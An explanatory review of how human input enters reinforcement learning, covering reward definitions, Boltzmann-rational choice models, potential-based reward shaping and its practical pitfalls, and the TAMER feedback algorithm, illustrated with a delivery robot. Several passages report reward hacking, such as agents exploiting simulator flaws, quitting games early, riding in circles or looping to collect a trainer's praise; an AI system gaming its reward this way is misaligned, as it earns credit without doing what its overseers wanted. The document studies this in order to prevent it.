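# How human input enters reinforcement learning: shaping rewards, feedback, demonstrations, corrections and preferences

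## What reinforcement learning needs from people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and in the standard setting a programmer writes the rule that produces it before training starts. This works well for board games, where the rules already define winning, and agents have surpassed human experts at Go. It works much less well for tidying a kitchen or driving through a city, because nobody has a formula for doing these things well.

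People can tell good behaviour from bad, and they can often demonstrate good behaviour themselves, so a large body of research asks how an agent can learn from what people demonstrate, approve of, correct or prefer. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child, and to John McCarthy, whose "Advice Taker" of 1959 was to learn from what people told it. The best-known application is the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits human feedback with a decisive role in that training.

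### The basic definitions

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

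A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ of states and actions. A short piece of a trajectory is a *segment*. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, in which later rewards may count for less:

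$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates how the discount factor $\gamma$ weights later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and with $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally, which is safe as long as the task is sure to end.

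The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The *action value* fixes the first action as well:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G \mid s_0 = s\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\right]$$

The *advantage* is the difference between them, and measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

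$$\mathrm{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Finally, the *visitation distribution*, which many authors call the occupancy measure, records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

In a never-ending task with $\gamma < 1$, the values $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ add up to one only after multiplication by $1-\gamma$. In a task of fixed length without discounting, they are expected counts of visits. The expected return is then the sum of visits times reward, $\sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$, a form that *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses for planning. This product separates the agent's behaviour, described by the visitation distribution, from its goal, described by the reward function. As *AutoQD* (2025) points out, policies and visitation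 distributions correspond one to one under standard assumptions, so $\rho^\pi$ completely describes what an agent does.

### A robot, a rug and three routes

A delivery robot can carry a parcel across a room by one of three routes. Route A takes 3 steps, one of them across a rug. Routes B and C avoid the rug but take 5 and 7 steps. Each step earns a reward of $-1$, and each rug step earns a further $-w$ because the owner dislikes wheel marks, but nobody has told the robot what $w$ is. There is no discounting. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates many kinds of human input with a robot that crosses a grid with a rug in it, and the delivery robot is a simplified variant of that example.

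The returns of the three routes are $-(3+w)$, $-5$ and $-7$. Suppose $w$, the owner's dislike of wheel marks, is $4$. Then the returns are $-7$, $-5$ and $-7$, and the robot should take B. A robot given only the penalty for each step will use $w = 0$, calculate returns of $-3$, $-5$ and $-7$, and take A every time. It will optimise the reward it was given perfectly, but for the owner, A is as bad as the longest route.

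If a policy picks each route with probability one third and $w = 4$, the value of the starting state is the average of the three returns, about $-6.33$. The advantage of choosing B is $-5 + 6.33 = 1.33$, while A and C each have an advantage of $-0.67$. The visitation counts give the same value. On average, the robot takes 5 steps and one third of a rug step, and $-5 - 4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx -6.33$.

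The robot doesn't need a precise estimate of $w$ to choose between A and B, because B is better whenever $w$ exceeds 2. But if someone parks a trolley across route B, the robot has to choose between A and C, and that choice depends on whether $w$ is above or below 4. Human input that settles one decision can therefore leave the reward too ambiguous to settle the next.

### Why people struggle to write the reward down

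The robot's reward is missing only one number, but in most real tasks more of the reward is missing. Reinforcement learning relies on what Murphy, following Richard Sutton, calls the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, and a person still has to work out how to write it.

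That person's first difficulty is to say what success is. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) considers a household robot that arrives in a new home and has to learn where its owners want things put away and which habits annoy them. The paper argues that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem itself, and that where the standard is a matter of taste and people's tastes are inconsistent, there may be no true reward to find. Even a clear instruction can be hard to express as a function of states and actions. Murphy's example is an agent in the video game Minecraft that has to shear a sheep for its wool, which is hard to verify from one frame of the game. MineDojo, a Minecraft simulator, therefore uses a model trained on a large collection of videos and text to score the last several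 frames against the instruction.

A programmer who writes a reward that only approximates the goal runs into *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases from the literature in which agents exploited flaws in a simulator, collected intermediate rewards without ever achieving the goal, or quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Similar behaviour in a care robot or a car could injure someone.

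The other difficulty is that in many tasks even a correct reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero for almost every state and action. A standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) counts among the hardest video games in reinforcement learning research for this reason. An agent that starts out acting at random has to reach the reward by chance before it can learn anything from it. If reaching the first reward takes twenty correct choices in a row, each between two actions, a random agent will succeed about once in a million attempts. When it does succeed, it still has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to the reward.

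The obvious remedy is to add smaller rewards for progress. This tends to bring back the first problem because, as Kaufmann and colleagues warn, the added rewards are often for behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself. An agent learns slowly when it is rewarded only for success, though such a reward is hard to cheat. Rewarding progress speeds up learning but gives the programmer many more chances to make a mistake.

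### Where human input can enter

Najar and Chetouani divide the learning process into stages, starting with the reward. Many algorithms estimate values from the reward and derive a policy from those values, while others learn a policy directly from the reward. The policy then makes the decisions. A person can intervene at any of these stages. Overriding a decision also changes what the agent experiences, and therefore the data it later learns from. Demonstrations supply such data directly, since many algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, including a human's.

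Where human input enters the algorithm matters because the same input can mean different things. Suppose the owner presses a button marked "good" as the delivery robot sets off along route B. If the algorithm treats the press as a reward, it adds the press to whatever rewards come later. If it treats the press as an action value, the press already includes the later rewards, so adding them would count them twice. If it treats the press as an advantage, the press compares B with what the robot usually does. Once the robot always takes B, the owner may then stop pressing even though she likes the route as much as before.

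The table lists the main kinds of input.

| Kind of input | What the person gives | With the delivery robot | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping reward | An extra reward on top of the task reward | A small bonus for getting nearer the destination | Reward |
| Evaluative feedback | Approval or disapproval of what the agent has just done | "Bad" when the wheels touch the rug | Reward, value or advantage, policy |
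| Demonstration | A trajectory of the person performing the task | Steering the robot along route B | Training data, or evidence about the reward |
| Intervention | A takeover or a changed action while the agent acts | Pushing the robot off the rug | Training data, sometimes the reward |
| Pairwise preference | A judgement of which of two trajectories or segments is better | "B rather than A" | Reward, sometimes the policy |

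These kinds of input differ a good deal in what they require of a person. People must be able to do a task to demonstrate it, but not to critique it. Zhang and colleagues compare the critic to a sports coach, who usually cannot match a professional athlete's performance but whose comments still help the athlete.

Researchers use the names loosely. Najar and Chetouani found that "feedback" meant approval in some papers and correction in others, while "advice" could mean nearly anything. The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" also varies in meaning. Kaufmann and colleagues apply it to a wide range of input that defines the agent's objective, but Metz and colleagues observe that many people now take it to mean learning from pairwise preferences alone. The table is also incomplete. People give instructions in words, and Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot also learn from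 being switched off, or from seeing that somebody has lined up the shoes by the door. They model all such input as a choice from a set of options.

### A model of how people choose

People press the wrong button, misjudge distances and lose interest. An algorithm that learns about a reward from human choices therefore needs a model of how those choices depend on the reward, mistakes included. The usual one is *Boltzmann-rational choice*. If a person chooses from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of trajectories, the probability of choosing $c$ is

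$$P(c) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, G(c)\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, G(c')\right)}$$

Here $G$ is the return under the reward that the person has in mind, and $\beta \ge 0$ measures the person's reliability. The person picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and picks the best option almost every time when $\beta$ is large.

Take the delivery robot with $w = 4$ and an owner with $\beta = 1$. Route B has weight $e^{-5} \approx 0.00674$, and A and C have weight $e^{-7} \approx 0.00091$ each. When all three routes are on offer, the owner chooses B with probability

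$$\frac{0.00674}{0.00674 + 0.00091 + 0.00091} \approx 0.79$$

When the choice is between A and B alone, the denominator loses one of its smaller weights and the probability of B rises to 0.88. The owner is no more careful than before, but has one fewer wrong option to choose. An algorithm with an incorrect list of the options the owner considered will therefore also misestimate how much the choice reveals.

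The probabilities in this formula depend only on differences in return. Murphy describes the same rule as a way for an agent to explore, and in his example estimated rewards of 4 and 6 give probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, just as $-7$ and $-5$ do for the owner. The formula is useful for learning because it also connects choices to $w$. If the owner did not mind the rug at all, so that $w = 0$, she would choose B over A with probability only 0.12. She is thus about seven times as likely to choose B if $w = 4$ as if $w = 0$, so seeing her choose B gives a robot evidence about how much she minds the rug.

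One reason to use this formula is its long record in psychology and economics. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits it to work by Luce in 1959 and still builds on it. Jeon and colleagues give another reason, a derivation. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some amount $\epsilon$ on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, which means roughly that it requires the fewest assumptions beyond $\epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ goes with a smaller $\beta$. The owner in the example, choosing among three routes with $\beta = 1$, falls short by about 0.43 of a step on average.

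The derivation starts from the assumption that we know only the average size of people's mistakes, but we often know more. An owner who consistently overestimates the length of route B makes the same mistake every time, and the formula can't represent that. It also doesn't cover people who are still finding out what they want, such as an owner who has never seen what wheels do to a rug and may well choose route A at first. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* stresses that Boltzmann rationality models a failure to optimise the true reward, not learning. To describe someone who learns, the paper has to add a separate assumption that the person's own estimate of the reward approaches the truth over time.

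## Reward shaping: adding guidance without changing the goal

The word "shaping" comes from animal psychology. A trainer rewards successive approximations, crude attempts at first and then only better ones, until the animal performs the whole act. B. F. Skinner wanted to train a rat to push a lever, which a rat may take a very long time to do on its own, so he rewarded any movement towards the lever. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) compares the rat to a reinforcement learning agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long task.

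In reinforcement learning, *reward shaping* usually means, more narrowly, that the programmer keeps the task reward $R$ and adds a shaping reward $F$. The agent trains on $R + F$, but people still judge it by $R$ alone. This lets a person pass on partial knowledge, such as roughly where the goal lies, without knowing how to reach it.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account of what went wrong. The agent earned a bonus for getting closer to the goal, with no matching penalty for moving away from it, so it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected rewards while the circle took it towards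 the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

The delivery robot can fail in the same way. Suppose the floor is a grid and the destination is three squares east of the start, with the rug on the first square in between. Route A goes straight across, route B goes round to the north in 5 steps, and route C goes round to the south in 7. To speed up learning, the owner adds a bonus of 3 for each step nearer the destination, with no penalty for stepping away. A step nearer now earns $-1 + 3 = 2$ and a step away still earns $-1$, so the robot gains 1 each time it takes a step and reverses it. Without discounting, it can increase its return indefinitely by doing this forever and never delivering the parcel. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ doesn't solve the problem, because stepping north from the start and back forever is worth about 49, while none of the three routes is worth more than 8.

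The bonus distorts the choice of route even if the robot never loops. Route C starts with two steps away from the destination, so it contains five steps towards it, compared with four on route B and three on route A. With $w = 3$, the returns become $-7 + 15 = 8$ for C, $-5 + 12 = 7$ for B and $-7 + 9 = 2$ for A. The robot will take the longest route, because the owner rewards it for regaining ground and adds no penalty for giving that ground up.

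### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus, and found a form that avoids them. The programmer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which works like height on a map. The shaping reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted change in potential:

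$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that every policy that is optimal under $R + F$ is then also optimal under $R$, and vice versa.

The reason is that the shaping rewards cancel. Along a trajectory of $T$ steps they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in the middle of the trajectory is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel, making this a telescoping sum. In a never-ending task with $\gamma < 1$ and bounded potentials, the term $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, the programmer can make this term zero by giving every final state a potential of 0. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, so all trajectories from the same start lose the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

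The same argument works from any state, which gives

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$$

where the prime marks values under the shaped reward. The advantage is the difference between these two quantities, so shaping doesn't change it at all. Klassen points out that the equations hold for every policy, not just the best one, and that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

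The owner can fix her bonus by setting $\Phi(s) = -3\,d(s)$, where $d(s)$ is the number of squares to the destination if the robot ignores the rug. A step nearer still earns a bonus of 3, but a step away now brings an extra penalty of 3. A two-step loop earns $2 - 4 = -2$, the same as before she added the bonus. The start has potential $-9$ and the destination 0, so the shaping adds 9 to every route's return. With $w = 4$, the returns of A, B and C become 2, 4 and 2, and B is still best by a margin of 2. The robot's optimal behaviour is the same with and without this kind of shaping, so an observer can't tell from that behaviour which of the two rewards it has. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses this ambiguity in general.

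### Is the potential form necessary?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the programmer can assume more about the task. Such a reward may still be harmless in some tasks.

Suppose the owner returns to her original bonus but cuts it from 3 to 0.1. A two-step loop now loses 1.9, and with $w = 4$ the robot correctly takes route B. But B earns the bonus four times and A only three times, so the robot switches from A to B once $w$ exceeds 1.9 instead of 2. If the owner's true $w$ is 1.95, the robot takes B even though she is slightly better off with A. A programmer who knows $w$ can check whether a bonus is harmless, but one who doesn't know the rewards or the transition probabilities needs a bonus that is safe whatever they are, and only bonuses based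 on potentials meet that requirement.

Researchers have since used additional assumptions to make other bonuses safe. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several methods for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and don't naturally take the potential form. Forbes and colleagues (2025) use the agent's own value estimates to correct such a bonus at every step, so that an action that is worse for the task never ranks above a better one. Their guarantee holds only if training settles on a stable policy. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, their method kept the benefit of curiosity, while earlier potential-style corrections did no better than exploration without shaping.

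### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, even a useless one. Ideally, $\Phi(s)$ would be $V^*(s)$, the value of $s$ under the best policy. Klassen notes that every state would then have an optimal value of zero in the shaped task, which would make learning easy. With $w = 4$, the robot's first step along route B raises this ideal potential from $-5$ to $-4$, so the step earns $-1 + 1 = 0$. Its first step onto the rug earns $-5$ from the task and $-2 + 5 = 3$ from shaping. The total is $-2$, the amount by which A is worse than B. The robot receives this difference after one step instead of having to learn it from whole trajectories.

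Nobody who needs reinforcement learning knows $V^*$ in advance, so Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates of it. Their agent started in one corner of a grid and had to reach the opposite corner, at a cost of 1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal could therefore expect to make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, which suggested the potential

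$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8}$$

where distance counts horizontal and vertical moves. They compared agents trained with $\Phi_0$, with half of $\Phi_0$ and with no shaping.

In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide in this task, because the way to the next flag may lead in the opposite direction. They used the number of flags instead:

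$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

Here $n$ is the number of flags the agent has collected and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. Each flag raises the potential by $t/5$, and the 0.5 is a guess that the agent is halfway to its next target. They also tried a finer estimate. Klassen concludes that the idea of potentials can help programmers find shaping rewards useful in practice.

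The theorem guarantees that the goal stays the same, but not that learning is faster. In 2003 work that Bahrpeyma reviews, Laud and DeJong attribute the benefit of shaping to a shorter *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that carries information about it. They show that when this horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task.

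### Shaping as a first guess

Many agents keep a table of estimated action values $Q(s,a)$ and revise one entry after each step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping gives such an agent nothing that it could not get from a different set of starting values. His proof uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adjusts $Q(s,a)$ by a fraction of the error

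$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a shaped agent starts with a table of zeros and receives $F$ on top of the task reward $r$, while an unshaped agent receives only $r$ but starts with $Q(s,a) = \Phi(s)$. Both agents' errors contain $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which comes from the shaped agent's reward and the unshaped agent's estimates. If both agents have the same experiences, their tables change by identical amounts and always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect an agent that chooses by comparing the values of its actions. Such agents include those that always take the highest-valued action, those that occasionally take a random one, and those that explore with the Boltzmann formula.

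Wiewiora's result shows how a potential can preserve the best policy and still slow learning. If the initial values in a task with a goal are below the true optimum, the agent may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In a deterministic environment, initial values that are too high keep this time polynomial, because the agent tries each overrated action and moves on once its estimate falls. The owner's potential of $-3\,d(s)$ is too low all along the robot's routes. At the start it is $-9$, while the best possible return is $-5$. A potential of $-d(s)$ is never too low, since the robot needs at least one step for each square. Both potentials preserve the best route, but $-d(s)$ is the better choice by Wiewiora's analysis.

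The equivalence was proved for agents that store their value estimates in tables, but most current agents estimate values with neural networks. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the result carries over, citing experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to the potential made shaping measurably more effective in agents with neural networks. In the idealised theory, the constant makes no difference.

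### Advice about actions, and advice that changes

A potential over states can express that a square is a good place to be, but it can't directly express advice such as "go north here". *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), therefore extends potentials to pairs of states and actions:

$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

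The sum still telescopes, but the remainder $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$ now depends on the agent's first action. The learned values equal $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$ and may rank the actions wrongly, so the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back when choosing an action.

These potentials are also awkward to write. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage action $a$ in state $s$, so sets $\Phi(s,a) = 1$ and all other potentials to 0. Without discounting, an agent that follows this advice receives a shaping reward of $0 - 1 = -1$, a penalty for doing what the expert wanted. To avoid this, the expert would also have to set potentials for the state-action pairs that come next, which requires knowing how the environment works.

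Potentials can also change during training, as the programmer or the agent learns more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the agent uses the current potential when it leaves a state and the updated one when it arrives at the next:

$$F_t(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

The agent then loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving, so the terms cancel as before.

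Harutyunyan and colleagues combined both extensions so that people could give advice as any reward function $R^\dagger(s,a)$ they liked. Their agent learns $\Phi$ as a second value function, with $-R^\dagger$ as its reward. Once $\Phi$ has converged for a given policy, it satisfies

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s',a')\right]$$

and rearranging this shows that the expected shaping reward, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')] - \Phi(s,a)$, equals $R^\dagger(s,a)$. The agent thus receives the advice just as the person wrote it, and the paper claimed that the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy still held.

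They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over 100 episodes because it found a loop that let it collect the bonus repeatedly, as in the bicycle example. An agent that received the advice through the learned potential learned significantly faster than one without advice. In a second task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The method beat four alternatives, including a plain bonus and no advice.

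However, the guarantee was wrong. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if $\Phi$ starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back when it chooses an action. But the offset in the learned values is the potential at the time of the visit, $\Phi_t(s,a)$, which is no longer zero after some training. When $F$ equals $R^\dagger$ on average, as in the convergence result, an agent that maximises $R + F$ is maximising $R + R^\dagger$, which is the same as using the plain bonus. Adding $\Phi_t(s,a)$ back recovers the right policy but also removes the guidance, because $-\Phi_t$ is the accumulated value of the advice. The good results on the grid cover only 100 episodes of learning and don't show which policy the agent would eventually settle on. Bahrpeyma classes the method with those that have mainly empirical support, because later work refuted the original claim.

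### Potentials from demonstrations

A person can also perform the task and let an algorithm build the potential from the demonstration, rather than writing the potential by hand. The potential is high where the agent does something similar to what the person did. If the owner steers the delivery robot along route B, those moves get a high potential and the robot will tend to try them early. If she steers it along route C instead, she may slow its learning, but the task reward still favours B and the robot can learn this from experience, whereas an agent that only copied her would keep taking C.

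Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration Through Shaping*, compared this approach with HAT, an earlier algorithm that also learns from demonstrations. Shaping needed significantly fewer demonstrations, learned much faster and handled suboptimal demonstrations better.

How well shaping copes with bad demonstrations depends on how the algorithm builds the potential. In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2015) compared two methods on three small benchmark tasks, including the cart and pole. Gaussian shaping, in which the potential falls off along a bell curve with distance from the demonstrated states, captured local information and sped up learning. The other method used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that explains the demonstrations, then derived the shaping from that function. This method could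 be more resilient to bad demonstrations.

### Where the guarantee breaks in practice

The proof needs every term in the sum to cancel, and ordinary features of training software can prevent this, for example at the end of an episode. Suppose the robot can end the episode either by delivering the parcel, for a return of $-5$, or by abandoning it in the hallway, for a return of $-8$. If the programmer gives the destination a potential of 0 but leaves the hallway at 6, then, apart from a constant that both outcomes share, shaping raises the return for abandoning the parcel by 6, to $-2$. The robot will now abandon the parcel. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that such leftover potentials change the solution the agent learns. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to 0. If the agent learns its potential during training, the programmer has to impose this condition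 explicitly, because learning alone doesn't guarantee it.

*Replay buffers*, which many agents use to store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, cause problems when the potential changes. Suppose the buffer holds the robot's step from a square with potential $-9$ to one with potential $-6$, and also the step back. The programmer then halves all the potentials, to $-4.5$ and $-3$. If the software keeps the old potential for the square the robot left but looks up the new one for the square it reached, the shaping reward is $-3 + 9 = 6$ for the step forward and $-4.5 + 6 = 1.5$ for the step back. Even after subtracting the penalty of 2 for the steps themselves, the loop gives a total reward of 5.5.

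Bahrpeyma distinguishes this mismatch from a consistent update, in which the software recalculates both potentials with the current function. The forward step then adds 1.5 to the reward, and the step back subtracts 1.5. This is ordinary potential-based shaping at that moment, but each update slightly changes the agent's learning problem, and the theorem does not establish that learning will converge.

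Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalisation, which programmers often use during training to keep rewards in a convenient range. Dividing every reward by the same fixed number does no harm, since it scales all returns equally. But if the divisor changes during training, the robot may receive 3 for a step forward and lose only 2 for the step back. Cutting off large rewards also breaks the cancellation. With the owner's potential, a step nearer earns 2 and a step back earns $-4$. If the software limits all rewards to the range from $-1$ to 1, these become 1 and $-1$, and the total for the loop changes from $-2$ to 0.

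### Adding to the reward, replacing it or leaving it alone

All these guarantees assume that the shaping reward is added to the task reward rather than replacing it. Bahrpeyma's framework uses the term *dynamic reward shaping* only for methods that add such a reward and revise it during training, and separates them from methods that use human guidance in other ways.

Some methods replace the task reward with a learned one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often does this when training language models, and so does TAMER, which learns from a trainer's live approval. Other methods reassign the reward the task already provides. They may spread the final score for a text over its individual words, or score a failed attempt as if the outcome it reached had been the goal.

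Other methods leave the reward unchanged and influence another part of the learning process, such as the choice of actions. This is a safer way to use arbitrary advice. The agent learns its values from the task reward alone, and the advice only biases its choices, with a weight that the programmer gradually reduces to zero. Bad advice can slow early training, but it does not affect the final policy as long as the agent keeps exploring enough to learn the true values.

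Bahrpeyma restricts the potential-based theorems to added rewards. A method that replaces the reward needs its own proof, and often there is no separate task reward that the proof can refer to. If the owner's approval is the only reward the delivery robot receives, the programmer can't check it against $R$ and must instead decide what the approval means.

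## Live feedback from a trainer, deliberate or involuntary

The simplest way to use a trainer's approval is to treat it as a reward. Pressing "good" adds 1 to the agent's return, pressing "bad" subtracts 1, and a standard algorithm maximises the total. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) names Cobot as the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment in this way. Cobot took part in an online text-based world and learned from users' reactions when to take actions such as proposing a topic of conversation.

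People don't usually think about how their praise adds up. If the owner of the delivery robot says "good" every time it turns onto route B, the robot can earn more reward by going back and repeating the turn than by delivering the parcel. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which agents fell into loops like this, for the same reason that the bicycle agent rode in circles.

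Researchers have therefore developed algorithms that treat approval as a judgment of what the agent has just done, though the algorithms differ in how they interpret it.

### Approval as a verdict on the long run

When the owner says "good" as the robot sets off along route B, she has already thought ahead to the clean rug and the delivered parcel. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built the TAMER algorithm ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") on this observation. An attentive trainer works out which action deserves credit and gives feedback soon after it, so learning from her becomes ordinary supervised learning, with the state and action as the input and her feedback as the label.

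A TAMER agent learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's feedback. At every time step it goes through the same loop:

1. It reads the feedback $h$ that the trainer has given since the previous step.
2. If $h$ is not zero, it calculates the error $h - \hat{H}(s,a)$ for the action it has just taken, and adjusts $\hat{H}$ to make the error smaller.
3. It observes the new state $s'$ and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, $\arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s',a')$.

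If the trainer has pressed nothing, the agent skips the update, because she may be distracted or may have stopped training altogether.

TAMER deliberately chooses actions short-sightedly because the trainer's feedback already accounts for long-term effects. In a supplement to the paper, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values from experience, into TAMER. The main changes are to replace the reward with $h$, set the discount factor to 0 and always take the action that looks best.

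The trainer directs the exploration, so an agent that never experiments doesn't get stuck as it normally would. She criticises an unwanted action until its predicted feedback falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. The agent needs to explore on its own only if there are good actions that the trainer doesn't know about. The predictions $\hat{H}$ don't have to match her feedback exactly, as long as they rank the actions in the same order.

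In fast tasks, the agent has already moved on by the time the trainer reacts. Knox and Stone therefore assume a probability distribution $f$ over her delay, and give each recent step a *credit* equal to the probability that she meant that step:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it. Suppose steps last 0.15 seconds and the delay is equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, since the trainer hasn't had time to react to it. The step before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The agent then adjusts $\hat{H}$ so that the weighted average of its predictions for these steps moves closer to $h$.

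### What TAMER agents learned

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris, where each action is the placement of a falling piece. Nine people trained agents with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. One earlier learning method needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But the best automatic methods eventually did far better, and a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further.

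The second test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out. Nineteen people trained agents for 20 episodes at a time. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), one tuned for its results over 3 episodes and one for its results over 20. The TAMER agents did better than the first version throughout. They beat the second for about five episodes and then performed about as well. The comparison favored Sarsa(λ), because its score left out the many practice runs used to tune it. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a background in computer science did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

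Both tests used a linear model of the trainer, which takes a weighted sum of features that a programmer has chosen. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network so that an agent could learn from the images on a screen. A network of this kind has far more parameters than a person can teach in a few minutes. They reduced the burden in two ways:

- Before any human took part, they trained the first layers of the network to compress pairs of game images, 51,200 numbers in all, into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the images. The trainer's feedback then only had to teach the small remaining part.
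- The agent stored all feedback and kept learning from it between presses. The trainers gave feedback about once every 25 time steps, while the agent ran an extra update from its store every 10.

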